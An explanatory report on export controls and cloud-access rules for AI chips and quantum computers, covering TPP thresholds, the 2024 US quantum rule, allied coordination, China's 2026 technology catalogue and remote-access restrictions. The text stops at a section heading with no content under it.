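# Governing access to quantum computers and AI compute: export rules, cloud controls and concentrated power

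## What quantum processors and AI compute are, and how people reach them

Quantum processors and AI compute are two kinds of scarce computing hardware with both civilian and military uses. AI compute means the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. A quantum processor computes with qubits, physical systems whose quantum behaviour certain algorithms can exploit. Few users own either kind of machine, and most rent time over the internet from a cloud provider, a company that runs the hardware. Governments decide which countries and firms may buy the machines, and operators decide who may log in. Supporters of these controls want to keep code-breaking and advanced military AI away from rivals and criminals. Critics say the controls concentrate power in a few companies and states.

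### Why large AI models need thousands of chips

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, engineers feed it text or images, measure the error in its predictions, adjust every parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeat. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. Sastry, Heim and colleagues write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that training is the most compute-intensive part of AI development, and that large-scale work often takes thousands of specialised chips in one cluster.

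Rough arithmetic shows why. Suppose a training run takes 10^27 operations (a round number, for illustration). NVIDIA lists its Rubin GPU, a current data-centre chip, at 17.5 million billion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and real jobs reach perhaps 40% of such a peak. At that rate, one chip would need about 4,500 years, and 50,000 chips about a month.

Large models also need many chips because of their memory requirements. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters takes up a terabyte, and a Rubin GPU holds 288 gigabytes, so running the model requires at least four chips. Training it takes several times more memory. The chips must also exchange results at every step, so a slow connection leaves them idle. NVIDIA builds a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs with links fast enough that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, they behave as a single accelerator.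 Data-centre builders then join many racks into a cluster.

Answering a question with a finished model (inference) takes far less computation than training the model, but a popular service answers millions of people at once. Processing speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, usually limits inference (IFP, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, 2025).

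The capacity of whole sites is usually measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centres from sources such as satellite images, defines this unit in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* as the peak performance of one H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022. Its directory entry *Colossus 2*, updated in late November 2026, puts that site at about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that just over 60 very large sites total about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That percentage is approximate because the count includes sites still under construction.

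Some worrying systems don't need this scale. Sastry and colleagues caution that specialised models have done impressive things with far less compute, and any rule based on chip counts can miss small models of that kind.

### How export law measures a chip

A dual-use item is a good, program or piece of know-how with both civilian and military uses. Governments publish control lists that describe these items by technical thresholds. A firm sending a listed item abroad may need an export licence, which is government permission for a given destination, user or use. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip-making know-how to a colleague who is a foreign national, US law treats the disclosure as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country, even if nothing leaves the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the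 American rules for dual-use items. BIS has described AI as a "quintessential dual-use technology", with civilian benefits in areas such as healthcare and education.

Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the US control list. The entry needs a number that separates a controlled chip from an ordinary one, and the main one is total processing performance, or TPP. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

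TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip handles several number formats, the highest result counts.

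NVIDIA's specification sheet for the Rubin GPU already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so its figures go straight in:

- at 4 bits, 35,000 trillion operations a second × 4 = 140,000
- at 8 bits, 17,500 trillion × 8 = 140,000
- at 16 bits, 4,000 trillion × 16 = 64,000

The Rubin GPU's TPP is therefore 140,000, about 29 times the 2023 entry's threshold of 4,800. NVIDIA advertises 50,000 trillion operations at 4 bits, but that figure assumes "sparse" data, which contains zeros the chip can skip, and the TPP formula uses only dense figures. A full rack of 72 GPUs has a total TPP of 10,080,000. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 applies to some data centres with a total above 12,000,000, which takes at least 86 Rubin GPUs to exceed.

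Multiplying by bit length keeps the comparison reasonably fair. Shorter numbers make a chip faster but increase calculation error, and a chip that doubles its speed by halving its bit length has the same TPP as before. TPP leaves out memory, though. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* points out that faster memory lets developers train larger models and use their chips more efficiently. In a January 2026 rule on sales to China, BIS set ceilings on both TPP and memory bandwidth.

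### What a quantum processor does

An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. A qubit has two amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1, and is in superposition while both are non-zero. Measurement gives 0 or 1, with probabilities equal to the squared sizes of the amplitudes, and ends the superposition. Qubits can also be entangled, which means their joint state can't be described one qubit at a time. A full description of *n* qubits takes 2^*n* amplitudes, or about a million billion for fifty qubits.

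Measuring fifty qubits returns only fifty bits, so a quantum computer cannot simply try every answer at once and read off the right one. *Understanding Quantum Computing and Its Policy Implications* (Rashid, 2026) uses the common but misleading picture of a computer that explores all the paths of a maze simultaneously. A machine that held every path in superposition and then measured would return one path at random. A useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers reinforce each other (interference), and researchers know how to do this for only some problems.

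A quantum program is a sequence of gates. Each gate is a brief operation on one or two qubits, carried out with a signal such as a microwave or laser pulse. IBM and Google make qubits from superconducting circuits. IBM's run at about 15 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero, in refrigerators often taller than a person. IonQ and Quantinuum use trapped ions, and PsiQuantum and Xanadu use light. D-Wave sells annealers, which settle towards good solutions to optimisation problems but do not run general gate programs.

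Slight vibration or warmth can corrupt any of these qubits. On good gate-based hardware, a two-qubit gate fails about once in a thousand tries, though some machines do better. At that rate, a program of a thousand gates finishes without an error only 37% of the time, and breaking a real encryption key takes billions of gates.

The remedy is to encode one reliable *logical* qubit across many error-prone *physical* ones. Extra qubits act as checks. The machine measures them over and over, and an ordinary computer infers from the pattern which errors have occurred, without disturbing the encoded information. In the best-studied scheme, the surface code, a square patch of width *d* uses 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits. If the physical error rate *p* is below a threshold of about 1%, the logical error rate per round is very roughly

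0.1 × (*p* / 0.01)^((*d*+1)/2)

With *p* at one in a thousand, a patch of width 11 (241 physical qubits) fails about once in ten million rounds, and a patch of width 25 (1,249 qubits) fails about once in a hundred trillion. Reliability improves very fast with size if the hardware is good enough, an effect Google's Willow chip showed in 2024. Other codes may need fewer physical qubits for each logical one. A headline qubit count means little unless the reader also knows whether the qubits are physical or logical and how often the gates fail.

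Physicists expect quantum computers to be good at simulating molecules and materials. Electrons in a molecule obey quantum mechanics, so an exact description on an ordinary computer grows exponentially with the number of electrons, while qubits can represent the same state directly. The other well-founded use is factoring large numbers. Claims about finance and logistics are less well founded, because the best-known general speed-up for searching reduces a million steps to about a thousand, and the overhead of error correction can cancel a gain of that size.

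Nobody has demonstrated that quantum computing accelerates the training of a large AI model, though Rashid writes that it accelerates AI training and the claim is common. Training means pushing trillions of words through enormous tables of numbers. An error-corrected superconducting machine might manage around a million logical steps a second on each qubit, while one Rubin GPU performs 17.5 million billion operations a second. Loading ordinary data into a quantum state is also slow. Theorists have proved quantum advantages for certain learning tasks that differ from language modeling, mostly ones with specially structured data or data from quantum experiments.

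### Shor's algorithm and recorded traffic

Public-key encryption lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. RSA, a widely used system, relies on multiplying two large primes being easy, while recovering them from their product is impractically slow on ordinary computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that would let a quantum computer recover the primes efficiently.

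The method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor *N* = 15, for example, one picks a number, say 7, and divides its powers by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, then 7 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Raising 7 to half of four gives 49, whose neighbours are 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and for 50 and 15 it is 5, which gives the factors 3 and 5. Some starting numbers don't work, in which case one picks another. With a real key, where *N* has 617 digits, the number of steps before the pattern repeats can have hundreds of digits, too many for any ordinary computer to step through. A quantum computer puts its qubits into a superposition of many exponents and computes the remainders for all of them together. It then applies gates that cancel the amplitudes inconsistent with the pattern's length. An ordinary computer can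 work out the factors from the measured result.

A closely related method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main public-key system. No publicly known machine can yet break the keys used in practice for either system, and estimates of how large such a machine would have to be keep changing.

A future quantum computer could still expose data sent today. When a browser connects to a bank, the two sides use public-key methods to agree on a session key and then encrypt everything else with it. Anyone who records the whole exchange could later use a code-breaking quantum computer to recover the session key and read the rest. Specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". It matters most for information that must stay secret for many years, such as health records or the names of intelligence sources. To forge a digital signature, however, an attacker needs the quantum computer at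 the time of the forgery.

Post-quantum cryptography replaces the vulnerable mathematics with problems that Shor's algorithm does not solve, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. It runs on ordinary computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued standards based on three post-quantum algorithms: CRYSTALS-Kyber for agreeing on keys, and CRYSTALS-Dilithium and SPHINCS+ for signatures. Switching to them protects future traffic but not messages that an adversary has already recorded.

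### One job on each kind of cloud

A start-up that wants to train a language model opens an account with a cloud provider and, for anything large, signs a contract for a block of chips over months or years. The provider sets the terms, checks who is paying and can refuse the business. It then allots machines, on which the customer's engineers usually run their own queue and decide which experiment goes first. They upload data and code, start the run and save copies of the half-trained model. They then download the finished parameters or leave them on the provider's machines to serve users. The data centre's operator controls power and network, meters usage and can shut the machines down, but it can run the customer's program without reading it.

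Several firms may be involved in one such job. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 2, but Epoch AI reports that Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection also use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates how much compute five leading developers use, whoever owns it. A rule that applies to owners would affect different companies from one that applies to users.

A quantum job is shorter, and the operator handles more of it. A chemist with an account on IBM's platform, for example, writes a circuit, which is a list of gates, and sends it over the network. The chemist's or the provider's software translates the circuit into gates that the particular device supports, and the job then waits in the provider's queue. Next, control electronics turn the gates into pulses, and the processor runs the circuit perhaps thousands of times, because each run yields only one random sample.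 The chemist gets back a count of each outcome. If the account is with a broker such as Amazon Braket, which sells time on several manufacturers' machines, the broker handles the contract and the manufacturer typically runs the hardware.

*Sovereign Quantum Clouds and National Control*, an industry commentary that favours national ownership, says the provider controls who runs jobs and when, what the logs record, where the data sits and whose law applies. The client's circuit can also reveal what kind of problem they are working on. The operator normally receives the circuit in readable form because the control system has to convert it into pulses. The exception is blind quantum computation, which lets a client use a remote quantum processor without revealing the computation to its operator.

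Research funders and host institutions can decide who uses public machines. SURF, the Dutch computing cooperative for research and education, operates the national supercomputer Snellius. The Dutch Research Council evaluates large requests for time on it, and SURF handles small ones directly. *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (Lane, Mittal and Torres-Knoop, 2026) examines how SURF might allocate time on a 16-qubit quantum computer connected to Snellius. Export law, the vendor's contract and the funders' priorities limit the options, and SURF decides within those limits.

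On both kinds of cloud, the user can be in one country and the hardware in another. Export licences traditionally cover the shipment of a machine, and for a long time US law largely did not require a licence to use one over a network. BIS (2026) said when announcing the November 2026 rule that it wanted to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

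### The two technologies as objects of control

Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are the easiest part of AI to govern. Unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy, chips are physical goods that a seller can withhold. Large clusters draw enough power to be conspicuous, officials can count processing capacity, and a handful of firms dominate key steps of production. But the chips are also a mass-market product. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Chips also change hands, and the November rule applies to later re-exports and transfers even when the current holder had no part in the original sale, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Weaker chips can also replace stronger ones. IFP calculated in December 2025 that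 Chinese laboratories with access to the older H200 could build training clusters as powerful as American ones at about 50% higher cost.

Quantum processors are nearly the opposite. Lane and colleagues call them "scarce and costly", and the manufacturer usually operates the machine or stays closely involved in its upkeep. A smuggled one would soon be of little use without people who can calibrate it. A buyer also can't simply combine small processors into a larger one. Two 50-qubit processors without a quantum link can't share entanglement, so they can only run the same small job twice as often, not act as a 100-qubit processor. These limits make access easier to withhold, but a control threshold is harder to write because quantum computing has no equivalent of TPP. For example, the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany owns a D-Wave annealer with more than 5,000 qubits that cannot run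 Shor's algorithm at all, whereas a gate-based machine with far fewer good qubits could run small versions of it.

The two technologies meet in practice. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out AI chips and also offer quantum services. Jülich has connected its annealer to JUPITER, one of Europe's largest supercomputers. The European Union's supercomputing programme chose six sites for quantum machines in 2023. AI also helps build better quantum computers. Rashid cites a German team that used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error training method, to discover new error-correcting codes.

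Beyond this, the comparison between quantum processors and AI compute is mostly an analogy. Quantum processors do not train language models, and AI chips cannot run Shor's algorithm at any size that matters. The code-breaking threat comes from one well-understood algorithm and begins only when a machine passes a certain size and quality, and potential victims can protect themselves beforehand by replacing their software. AI models tend to improve gradually as compute grows, across many uses at once, and no similar software replacement would protect against all of those uses.

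## The case for controlling hardware at the border

The case for controlling hardware rests on four properties that Sastry and colleagues identified: governments can detect chips, withhold them and count them, and few firms can make them. A thief can also copy a finished model's parameters endlessly but can't copy a stolen chip.

A government can use these properties to see who can build advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce its rules by cutting off supply. Export licensing partly serves all three purposes. Officials learn from applications who wants chips, how many, and for what. Refusing a licence leaves the chips for other buyers, and the threat of refusal helps officials enforce any conditions attached to an approval.

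Blocking a chip sale is effective because the supply chain is narrow. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips. A new entrant would need many years and a great deal of money to match either firm. So a buyer that NVIDIA has to turn away can't easily order an equivalent chip elsewhere, and a government only has to supervise a few sellers. Export controls also place little burden on ordinary users, because officials can block a shipment without reading anyone's prompts or code.

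Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which measures are desirable, and they do not prescribe export controls. They would exempt small-scale computing and use compute controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting before harm occurs. They also want governments to revisit the thresholds periodically. A fixed threshold covers more ordinary products every year as hardware improves, while better algorithms let developers do more with chips below it.

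BIS puts more weight on military use. In *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024), agency head Alan Estevez argued that aligned controls make it much harder for adversaries to develop and deploy these technologies in threatening ways. On this view, a control is worth having even if it only delays a rival, because the delay gives the country imposing it time to prepare. Judging whether the delay is real, and what it costs, requires evidence from the chip market.

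The argument fits quantum processors less well than AI chips. A quantum computer doesn't draw enough power to stand out, and no company dominates the field as NVIDIA does AI chips. BIS describes quantum research as "substantially a global endeavor", spread over universities, start-ups, large companies and national laboratories. But a quantum computer is still a physical object and depends on specialised refrigerators, amplifiers and materials that few firms make. The US rule of September 2024 therefore covers the parts and tools as well as the finished machine.

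### How the 2024 quantum rule measures a computer

BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) took effect on 6 September 2024 and created entry 4A906 for quantum computers. Since there is no quantum equivalent of TPP, the entry pairs two numbers. One is the count of physical qubits. The other is the error rate of the controlled-NOT or C-NOT gate, which flips one qubit if another is 1. A machine needs a licence if its error rate is at or below the limit for its size:

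| Physical qubits | C-NOT error at or below |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | any error rate |

The entry counts only qubits that operators can calibrate, set to a starting state, apply gates to and read out, and that perform to the machine's specification. The qubits must also be "connected", meaning that the machine can carry out a two-qubit operation on any pair, through intermediate qubits if necessary. The error rate is an average over neighbouring pairs, before any error correction. The entry covers gate-based machines and a variant that computes through a sequence of measurements. It excludes annealers of any size, including the 5,000-qubit D-Wave machine at Jülich.

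The limits loosen as machines grow because a larger machine has more qubits to spare for error correction and can tolerate worse gates. BIS writes that the tolerable error rate levels off at around 2,000 qubits, at about 1%, which is close to the threshold of the surface code. BIS also wanted to control small machines with excellent gates, because they might be easier to scale up than large machines with poor gates.

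BIS justifies the starting point of 34 qubits as a sign of "a high level of technological sophistication". The control targets the skill of building good qubits, on the theory that whoever can make 34 of them at that quality is on the way to making thousands. The threshold has little to do with what a 34-qubit machine can compute today, since anyone with one large server can simulate it exactly. A full description of 34 qubits takes 2^34 amplitudes, or about 17 billion. At 16 bytes each, they take up 275 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single Rubin GPU. The threshold therefore does not mark the point at which a machine becomes dangerous, but there is a defensible reason to act early. A control that began only when a machine could break encryption would come too late to withhold the knowledge of how to build one.

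Quantinuum's Helios, a trapped-ion computer launched in November 2025, shows how the table works. It has 98 qubits, and the company reported an average two-qubit fidelity of 99.921%, which is an error rate of 0.079%. Helios can bring any two ions together, so it meets the connection test. Its qubit count puts it in the first row, where the limit is 0.01%. Its error rate is about eight times that limit, so on those figures the computer part of the entry does not cover it. If Quantinuum added two qubits and kept the same error rate, Helios would move to the second row, where the limit is 0.1%, and would need a licence.

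Google's Willow chip also fell outside the 2024 thresholds at launch, but for a different reason. It has 105 qubits, so the error limit is 0.1%, and Google reported an average two-qubit error of about 0.33% for the version it used to demonstrate error correction. Two of the most advanced processors of recent years were therefore not controlled at launch, though they did not miss the thresholds by much. A small improvement can bring a machine under control, and because the thresholds change in steps, a manufacturer has some reason to stop at 99 qubits in a model meant for export.

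A machine outside the table may still need a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List, the US government's list of restricted foreign parties.

### Refrigerators, silicon and foreign staff

Entry 4A906 also covers qubit chips, control components and measurement devices if their makers specially designed them for a controlled computer. Other entries cover equipment that a rival would need to build its own:

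- Refrigerators that deliver at least 600 microwatts of cooling at or below a tenth of a degree above absolute zero for more than 48 hours. BIS reasoned that builders of larger quantum computers usually buy the most powerful systems and that basic researchers tend to use smaller ones, but conceded that the distinction "is not clear-cut".
- Ordinary silicon circuits designed to work at 4.5 degrees above absolute zero or colder. Most control electronics now sit outside the refrigerator and connect to the qubits by cable, and the number of cables becomes a barrier as qubits multiply. Circuits that survive the cold could move inside.
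- Low-noise amplifiers that read out the very weak signals from qubits.
- Cryogenic wafer probers, which test many qubit devices quickly at low temperature and so shorten each round of design.
- Silicon and germanium enriched in isotopes without nuclear spin. In ordinary silicon, some nuclei behave like tiny magnets and disturb the qubits.

The enriched materials are probably the easiest of these to police. Sellers already ship them with certificates of isotopic composition, so an inspector can compare the certificate with the legal limit. The refrigerators are harder to police because a university physics laboratory may want a powerful one for purposes unrelated to quantum computing.

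Related entries cover software and technical know-how for developing or producing the qubit chips, control components and measurement devices, but not for the assembled computer. BIS seems to have judged that the valuable knowledge lies in making those parts.

Exporters need a licence to send these items to any destination. BIS presumes it will approve applications for a group of mostly allied countries and deny them for countries of concern, which include China, Russia and Iran. It decides the rest case by case, asking whether the export could add to the military potential of a country of concern or destabilise a region. Under the main exception, called Implemented Export Controls, exporters don't need to apply for a licence to ship an item to a country that has adopted equivalent technical controls on it. BIS estimated that the rule, which also covers chip-making and metal 3D-printing equipment,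 would generate about 800 additional submissions.

Export controls were harder to apply to people than to equipment. Under the usual deemed-export rules, an American laboratory would need a licence to show controlled qubit-chip technology to a newly hired Chinese physicist. BIS expected that requirement to be "devastating to the continued progress" of the field. Temporary residents earn more than half of the quantum-related degrees from American universities, and the United States competes with other countries for scarce specialists.

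BIS instead gave standing permission for such releases. An employer that shares controlled quantum technology with a national of a country of concern must report each year roughly what it would have put in a licence application, and must tell BIS within 30 days if the person's employment ends. BIS can still require a licence for an individual whose access looks inconsistent with national security. Specialists from other countries need no deemed-export licence for this technology.

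In *US Puts Export Controls on Quantum Computers* (Zhang, 2024), Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, said the agency was keeping the status quo while it gathered information, "almost certainly" to decide later whether to change it. Carl Williams, a consultant and former NIST scientist, thought the outcome could have been worse but was a heavy burden for small companies, which often have no export lawyers. Kate Timmerman, who runs the Chicago Quantum Exchange, welcomed the clarity and saw a deliberate effort to avoid restricting joint research.

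Wolf's description fits the text, since BIS asked for comments on what would happen if it withdrew the permission. The compromise also indirectly supports the basic argument for hardware controls. BIS applied strict licensing to things it can stop at a port, but settled for knowing who had access to knowledge that people carry in their heads. A determined government could therefore still learn a good deal by sending students and hiring them back. Executive Order 14411, the US quantum order of June 2026, also addresses the protection of quantum technology.

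### Why the allies acted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement

Western governments would normally add a new dual-use technology to their export control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that maintains common lists and decides by consensus. Russia is a member, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, other members have struggled to get significant new entries approved.

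BIS says only that the Wassenaar Arrangement had not yet adopted the quantum controls, and that US law requires the government to keep seeking their adoption there. In the meantime, several states agreed on the technical text among themselves, and each wrote it into national law. US control lists now have a separate numbering series for items that partner countries also control but Wassenaar does not.

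Export controls on quantum hardware work better when supplier countries adopt them together. Bluefors, one of the leading makers of the coldest refrigeration systems, is Finnish. If only the United States refused to sell, a buyer in China could order from Finland, so American suppliers would lose the sale and the buyer would still get the equipment. The US exception for countries with equivalent controls gives other governments a commercial reason to join, because their companies can buy American quantum equipment with less paperwork once their own rules match.

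The partners moved at different times. Britain's controls on quantum computers took effect in April 2024, starting from the same 34 qubits, and Japan added quantum computers and cryogenic circuits to its list later that year. France and Spain acted through national measures because the European Union's common list largely follows what the multilateral regimes agree. The EU then added quantum computers, cryogenic systems and related components to the common list, effective November 2025, which gave all 27 members the same text. The Dutch government began requiring licences for some of ASML's advanced lithography machines in September 2023, also under national rules, and that decision probably affects the supply of AI chips more than any of the quantum controls do.

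Export controls can differ even between countries with matching control lists. Each government decides its own licence applications, so two countries with identical thresholds can treat the same Chinese customer differently. American rules also cover later re-exports of controlled goods, while European rules mostly cover goods leaving European territory. The EU has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule, so a physicist who would appear in a company's annual report to BIS might work on the same kind of technology in Delft without anyone notifying an export authority.

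A coalition like this can act faster than Wassenaar because Russia has no vote, but it covers fewer countries. China has never been a member of Wassenaar, but countries such as India, Turkey and South Africa are, and a smaller group has to persuade each of them separately.

### AI chip rules since October 2022

American controls on AI chips have gone through more versions, and each revision shows how hard it is to write a good threshold. On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the rate of data transfer between chips, including NVIDIA's A100. NVIDIA soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which was legal because it cut the transfer rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. It kept the A100's processing speed and was nearly as useful for many purposes.

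BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the transfer-rate test and relying mainly on TPP. NVIDIA then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400 but very fast memory. That made it weak for training but strong for inference. The US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, then agreed a few months later to let sales resume.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to apply the hardware argument. It was based on the premise that if controls applied only to China, chips would still get there through other countries. Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions for close allies, conditions for a large middle group, and the strictest treatment for China and countries under arms embargoes. BIS allowed most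 countries in the middle group a total of 790 million TPP each over three years, equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP per chip. Companies could get more through special authorisations if they accepted security conditions.

The rule would also have required licences for the parameters, or weights, of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its drafters evidently thought chip controls would be less effective if a buyer could obtain the trained models by file transfer.

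BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration said it would rescind the rule, arguing that it burdened American firms and insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The administration formally rescinded it in November 2026. A supporter of the rule could reply that the problem it addressed remained, and BIS evidently partly agreed, because its rule on remote access the same month dealt with data centres in third countries.

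In January 2026, BIS began reviewing applications to export chips in the class of NVIDIA's H200 to China case by case. Previously, it had generally presumed it would refuse licences for advanced chips. A chip qualifies for this review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. A Rubin GPU has a TPP of 140,000, almost seven times the limit. Exporters must show, among other things, that American customers have enough supply, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Shipments of a given product to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers.

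In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, rejected the older goal of staying a couple of generations ahead and called for as large a lead as possible. The January 2026 policy is closer to the older goal. It lets China buy chips well behind the best and earns American firms revenue they would otherwise lose. The cap on volume partly answers the objection that enough weaker chips can replace stronger ones, but the cap rises automatically with sales in the United States.

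In June 2026 the Commerce Department went beyond hardware and applied export controls to an advanced AI model, allowing its release to specific trusted partners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two novel aspects of this action. If the controlled item is the model itself, rather than its weights or source code, this would be the first time Commerce had controlled a model in this way. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also took the position that giving someone access to a model is an export. This position matters for border controls because it covers people who query a model from abroad without ever receiving its weights, which makes the user's location much more important than the hardware's.

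### China's Announcement No. 48

China has its own list of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts it as one of China's three main export control documents, alongside two lists of dual-use items. China added battery-manufacturing technology to the list in July 2025, and AI next. CSET took the battery addition as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in that technology.

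On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued *Announcement No. 48* (2026), which proposed additions to the catalogue and created a registration duty that applied immediately.

The registration duty covers anyone exporting the technologies on the proposed list and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it transfers ownership of such a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the ownership or control of a foreign party. Exports that had begun but not finished also count, and the ministry can name further cases. The company must state who the parties are, where the technology is going, what it is for and how much money is involved. The duty is to inform the government, not to obtain a licence. *What is the "Chinese AI ban" about?* (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026), published by a commentary account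 linked to Chinese state media, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing.

The proposed list was open for comment until 15 November 2026. It has 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the others in biomedicine and solar power. Exports of 14 would be prohibited and exports of 26 restricted, which means that a company could apply for permission. Rong (2026), in *China's "AI ban" shakes the world*, sets out the tests for large models. A model's core technology would be restricted if any one of these applied:

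- training took at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

A model of any size would also be restricted if it serves users and was trained on data the state classes as "important". Export would be prohibited if the training data were classed as "core", the higher category.

The first test uses the same threshold as the abandoned American rule on model weights, 10^26 operations. More models will soon meet it, since 50,000 Rubin GPUs running at the 40% of peak speed assumed earlier would perform that many operations in a little over three days. Caixin's *China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power* (2026) confirms the parameter threshold, and Rong names three Chinese models above it (Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0). The ranking test looks the hardest to apply, because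 a competitor's new release can push a model out of the top ten overnight and different benchmarks produce different top tens.

The draft also covers hardware, though as know-how instead of finished goods. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions design technology for AI chips that place or stack several components in one package. Yuyuan Tantian adds the fast connections between chips and between machines in large clusters. Rong puts both chips and clusters in the restricted category. China is still trying to buy advanced chips while it proposes to guard its methods for designing and connecting them. These aims are consistent, because a country that is behind in manufacturing can still be ahead in ways of getting more from the hardware it has.

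The exemptions show the difficulty of controlling software more clearly than the thresholds do. Xie and Huang (2026) report in *Commerce ministry explains the revision of the catalogue in detail* that technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would stay outside the catalogue. This exemption is unavoidable, since no government can recall a file that people all over the world have downloaded. Future open-source releases of AI technology would also get automatic licences, though this is a choice rather than a necessity. As a result, Rong expects little practical effect on open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, however large they are. ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu keeps closed, would not benefit from the exemption for public technology.

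The draft also does not cover ordinary use from abroad. A foreign developer who queries a closed Chinese model over the internet receives answers but not the technology, and the ministry's spokesperson told Xie and Huang that the controls do not apply to such access. They would apply to installing a restricted model on servers overseas, with automatic licences in lower-risk cases such as a company's own overseas cloud. The US Commerce Department took nearly the opposite position in June, when it treated access itself as an export and so claimed the power to control a model's use as well as its transfer.

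The Chinese government seems mainly to want to prevent whole companies from leaving. Rong traces the policy partly to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities ordered the parties to undo the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Customs officers could not have stopped the transfer, because it did not require shipping any physical goods across the border. The registration duty now applies when a foreign buyer takes control.

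The ministry says the revision is routine and aimed at no particular country. Yuyuan Tantian contrasts it with American policy, which sorts countries into tiers by how much Washington trusts them. The contrast holds for the model thresholds, which apply to every destination. But the Chinese draft would give members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes, easier treatment for technology they need for joint projects. This is fairly similar to the exception that Washington offers to countries with matching quantum controls.

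## The case for controlling access through the cloud

Export licences control who may own a chip, but most users of AI compute don't own the chips they use. Until recently, a company in Shenzhen that could not import NVIDIA's best GPUs could rent the same GPUs from a data centre in Malaysia, upload its data, train a model there and download it without the chips leaving Malaysia. Supporters of cloud controls conclude that border controls do little if barred buyers can still rent chips. Representative Bill Huizenga makes this argument in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026): "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either."

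*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that sells Chinese companies computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, some of them in Malaysia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and NVIDIA. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips into China, which would be smuggling that the older rules already forbid. But American law did not generally treat renting out chips without moving them as an export.

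Cloud access is also easier to withdraw than hardware. If a customer turns out to be a front for an army, a chip seller can't take the chip back, but a cloud provider can cut the customer's allowance or close the account the same day. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made this argument in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). This is a reason to prefer supervised renting to a ban.

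### Why using a computer was not exporting it

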